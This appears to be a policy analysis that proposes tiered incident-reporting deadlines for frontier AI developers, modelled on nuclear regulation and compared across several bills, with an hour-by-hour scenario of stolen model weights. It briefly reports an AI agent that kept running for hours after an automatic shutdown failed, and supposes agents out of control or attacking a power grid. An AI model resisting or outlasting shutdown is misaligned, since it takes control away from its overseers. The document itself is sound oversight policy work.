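American nuclear plant operators already have to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, under a rule called 10 CFR 50.72.

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly; the operator begins a shutdown that its safety limits require |
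| 8 hours | A safety barrier has seriously deteriorated; an ambulance takes a contaminated person to hospital |
| 60 days | The written report on many of these events is due, including the cause and the repairs |

In an emergency, two other deadlines come before the one-hour limit. Operators must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing the signs, then notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. They call the NRC immediately afterwards, so the officials who might have to evacuate people hear before the national regulator does. The first deadline also makes it harder for operators to gain time by delaying the declaration that starts the other deadlines.

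In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required a call within one hour for every event on its list. It later extended the deadline for less urgent events to four hours and then eight, and in 2000 it extended the limit for written reports from 30 days to 60. An operator can also withdraw a notification if later analysis shows that the event was not reportable, so calling early carries less risk.

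A separate NRC rule applies the same three limits to cyberattacks. The operator has one hour to report an attack that harmed an important safety or security function, four hours if the attack could have done so, and eight hours if there are signs that somebody is gathering information for an attack. The operator must instead record weaknesses in the plant's defences in an internal log within 24 hours. The log is a promising model for AI near misses, because staff would have to write each one down promptly but wouldn't have to telephone the government about it.

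The comparison is imperfect because reactor staff can use instruments and written operating limits to recognize when something has gone wrong, but nobody has agreed on equivalent limits for an AI agent. The NRC also has inspectors who work at the plants and staff on duty day and night to answer the telephone. Its experience is a good argument for ranking events by urgency, but it does not prove that a four-hour deadline works better than a six-hour one.

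### Deadlines that match the danger

A similar scheme for frontier developers might look like this. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but there are good reasons for their order.

| Situation | First notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is still growing, for example because an intruder is inside or an agent is still out of control | Telephone call within 4 hours | Regulator, and the police if there may be a crime or a threat to life |
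| The incident affects an outsider whom the developer can identify | Warning within 24 hours, or at once if life is at risk | That person or organisation |
| A serious breach or control incident, even if the developer has contained it | Written notice within 72 hours | Regulator |
| A near miss | Monthly summary | Regulator |
| Any incident serious enough for a written notice | Short statement within 30 days, unless an official approves a delay | The public |

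A one-hour limit would probably be too short for most AI incidents. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. With a one-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to call while staff were still trying to stop the agent, whereas with a four-hour limit it could have reported that they had succeeded. But if an agent is attacking a power grid, the developer should call immediately.

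The 72-hour limit for the written notice matches the one used by New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, so companies would not have to learn a new deadline. The notice should give the systems affected, the steps taken so far, the main unknowns and the dates, with each date marked as known or estimated. The developer could then send updates every two weeks and a final report 60 days after containing the incident, or six months after the first notice if that comes sooner.

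Near misses are harder to schedule. They could go into the summaries of risk from internal use that state law and the FRONTIER Act already provide for, normally every three months. But only about six weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI in late May and the Hugging Face breach in July, so a summary covering April to June might have arrived too late to help. A monthly summary could have reached the regulator in June, and staff would have had to write it even sooner. Companies should report recurring near misses without waiting for the end of the month.

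The public statement comes last because an intruder can read it. The developer could state what happened, when, and whether anyone needs to act, and release the technical details later. It should publish the statement sooner if it cannot identify or reach everyone at risk.

### Stolen weights, hour by hour

Suppose a publicly traded American developer sells its best model in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice. At 9:00 on Monday 12 April 2027, its security staff find that an intruder has copied that model's complete weights. The intruder is still inside the network and can reach the servers that are training the next model, so the company halts the training run. Nobody has been physically harmed.

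Many existing rules might seem to apply, but most have conditions that this theft does not meet, at least on Monday morning.

| Rule | Due | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, emergency notice | Tuesday 13 April, 9:00 | The theft already counts as a critical safety incident and threatens life |
| NIS2, first warning | Tuesday 13 April, 9:00 | The developer provides a service that NIS2 covers, and the incident is significant |
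| New York and Illinois, ordinary report | Thursday 15 April, 9:00 | The theft has led to death or injury |
| GDPR | Thursday 15 April, 9:00 | The intruder reached personal data and put people's rights at risk |
| CIRCIA | Thursday 15 April, 9:00 | The final rule is in force and covers the developer and the incident |
| EU code of practice | Saturday 17 April | The theft counts as a serious incident under the AI Act |
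| SEC Form 8-K | Four business days after the company finds the theft material | The theft is material |
| California, ordinary report | Tuesday 27 April | The theft has led to death or injury |

On these facts, the company would certainly have to consider the SEC rule and would probably file a report under the EU code. It would not have to report to California, New York or Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by 9:00 on Thursday, and Moran's bill by the following Monday or sooner. None of these rules makes the halted training run reportable by itself.

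The first conflict is between investors' right to know and the effort to remove the intruder. If the board decides on Monday afternoon that the theft is material, the public filing is due on Friday 16 April. A board that quickly reaches the right conclusion therefore has less time to secure the network before the filing alerts the intruder, unless the US Attorney General approves a delay.

The reports could also contradict one another. If the developer told the European Commission by Saturday that it had suffered a serious cybersecurity breach, it would struggle to explain to the SEC a week later why it was still deciding whether the breach was material.

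A third conflict could arise if the police ask the company to leave the intruder's access open for a few days so they can trace where the weights went. That could be reasonable if only the company is at risk, but it is much harder to justify if the intruder can use the same access to attack a customer. A good rule would let officials delay the public statement, but would let them delay warning a victim only if a named official put the reason and an end date in writing.

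Under the staged scheme, the same fortnight might go as follows.

| Time | What happens | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 April, 9:00 | Staff find the theft and the intruder | Nothing yet, but staff record the time and preserve the logs |
| Monday, 9:40 | The company halts the training run | Nothing separate, since the first call will mention it |
| Monday, by 13:00 | Staff are still tracing the intruder | A call to the regulator and the FBI, naming the model and a contact person |
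| Monday, 16:00 | Staff discover that the intruder also copied a hospital's access keys | A call to the hospital, telling it which keys to replace |
| Wednesday 14 April, 15:00 | The company shuts the intruder out | A brief update to the regulator |
| Thursday 15 April, by 9:00 | The investigation continues | The written notice, including the reason for the halt |
| Friday 16 April | The board finds the theft material | Nothing yet, but Form 8-K is due by Thursday 22 April |
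| Monday 26 April | The company is ready to resume training | A notice to the regulator of what it has changed and how it tested the changes |
| Wednesday 28 April | Training resumes | Nothing further |

The company should make its first call to the regulator on a line outside its own network. It needs to say only that an intruder has copied the weights and is still in the network, and that the company has stopped a training run. The regulator could then offer help, warn other developers to look for the same intruder, and tell its counterparts in Europe.

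The hospital hears on Monday afternoon, about six hours, and probably much longer, before anyone could reasonably expect the developer to understand the whole attack. It does not need to know that the thief also took a frontier model. The public learns at least the outline of the theft by 22 April, after the intruder has lost access. If the company were private, the 30-day limit would require a statement by 12 May.

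The final report would be due on 13 June, 60 days after the company shut the intruder out. Counting from the end of the incident would not work, because a theft of weights has no obvious end when the thief may still have the copy years later.

### What it would cost

Answering urgent calls at any hour is affordable. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees. If each cost $300,000 a year, the duty desk would cost $1.5 million a year. It would also need on-call engineers who could understand the developer's report.

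LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, notes that GAAIA would have authorised $100 million a year for the office in charge of its rules. The FRONTIER Act authorises nothing comparable, and its registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. The title of one critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, summarises the problem fairly. A four-hour deadline would achieve little if nobody were available to receive the report.

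The paperwork would be cheap for developers. Ten urgent incidents a year, each taking 100 hours of staff time at $300 an hour, would cost $300,000. The first few hours would cost more than that average suggests, unless a duty officer can report an incident without interrupting the engineers. To limit the harm from false alarms, developers should state how confident they are in each early warning and promptly withdraw any that prove wrong.

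### Where the proposals disagree

The 72-hour and seven-day deadlines can be reconciled because the FRONTIER Act requires three basic facts at the first deadline, whereas Moran's bill requires a detailed description. A law could require the basic facts within 72 hours and the description within seven days.

The disagreement over near misses is more serious. GovAI would make reporting them compulsory, the Frontier Model Forum generally prefers voluntary channels, and the FRONTIER Act leaves them out. Moran's bill covers them only when luck prevented the harm. Under that bill, a developer whose last safeguard stopped an agent after three others had failed would have no near miss to report, although other developers could learn a good deal from those three failures.

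The bills also differ on what governments may do with a report. Moran's bill would bar them from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty or prevent danger. This should encourage candour, but it could leave officials unsure whether they may act on a fault that is not yet dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban in its reporting section, and it lets state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break the reporting rules. Moran's bill lets the Secretary demand records and testimony to check compliance, while the FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary no similar power to investigate an incident.

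The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. Linking reports to that power could save lives in an emergency, but it may also make a developer more nervous about making its first report.

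According to the same summary, the bill is meant to override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. One federal report would be simpler than three state reports and would cover more incidents. But the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up its reporting system. Unless the state rules stayed in force until the system was ready, developers could have no AI-specific office to report to for as long as that took.

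Finally, the proposals differ on who should report. The FRONTIER Act uses a computing power threshold to decide, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law. Moran's bill avoids this by letting the Secretary choose developers based on what their models can do, but nobody would have to report until the Secretary had chosen.
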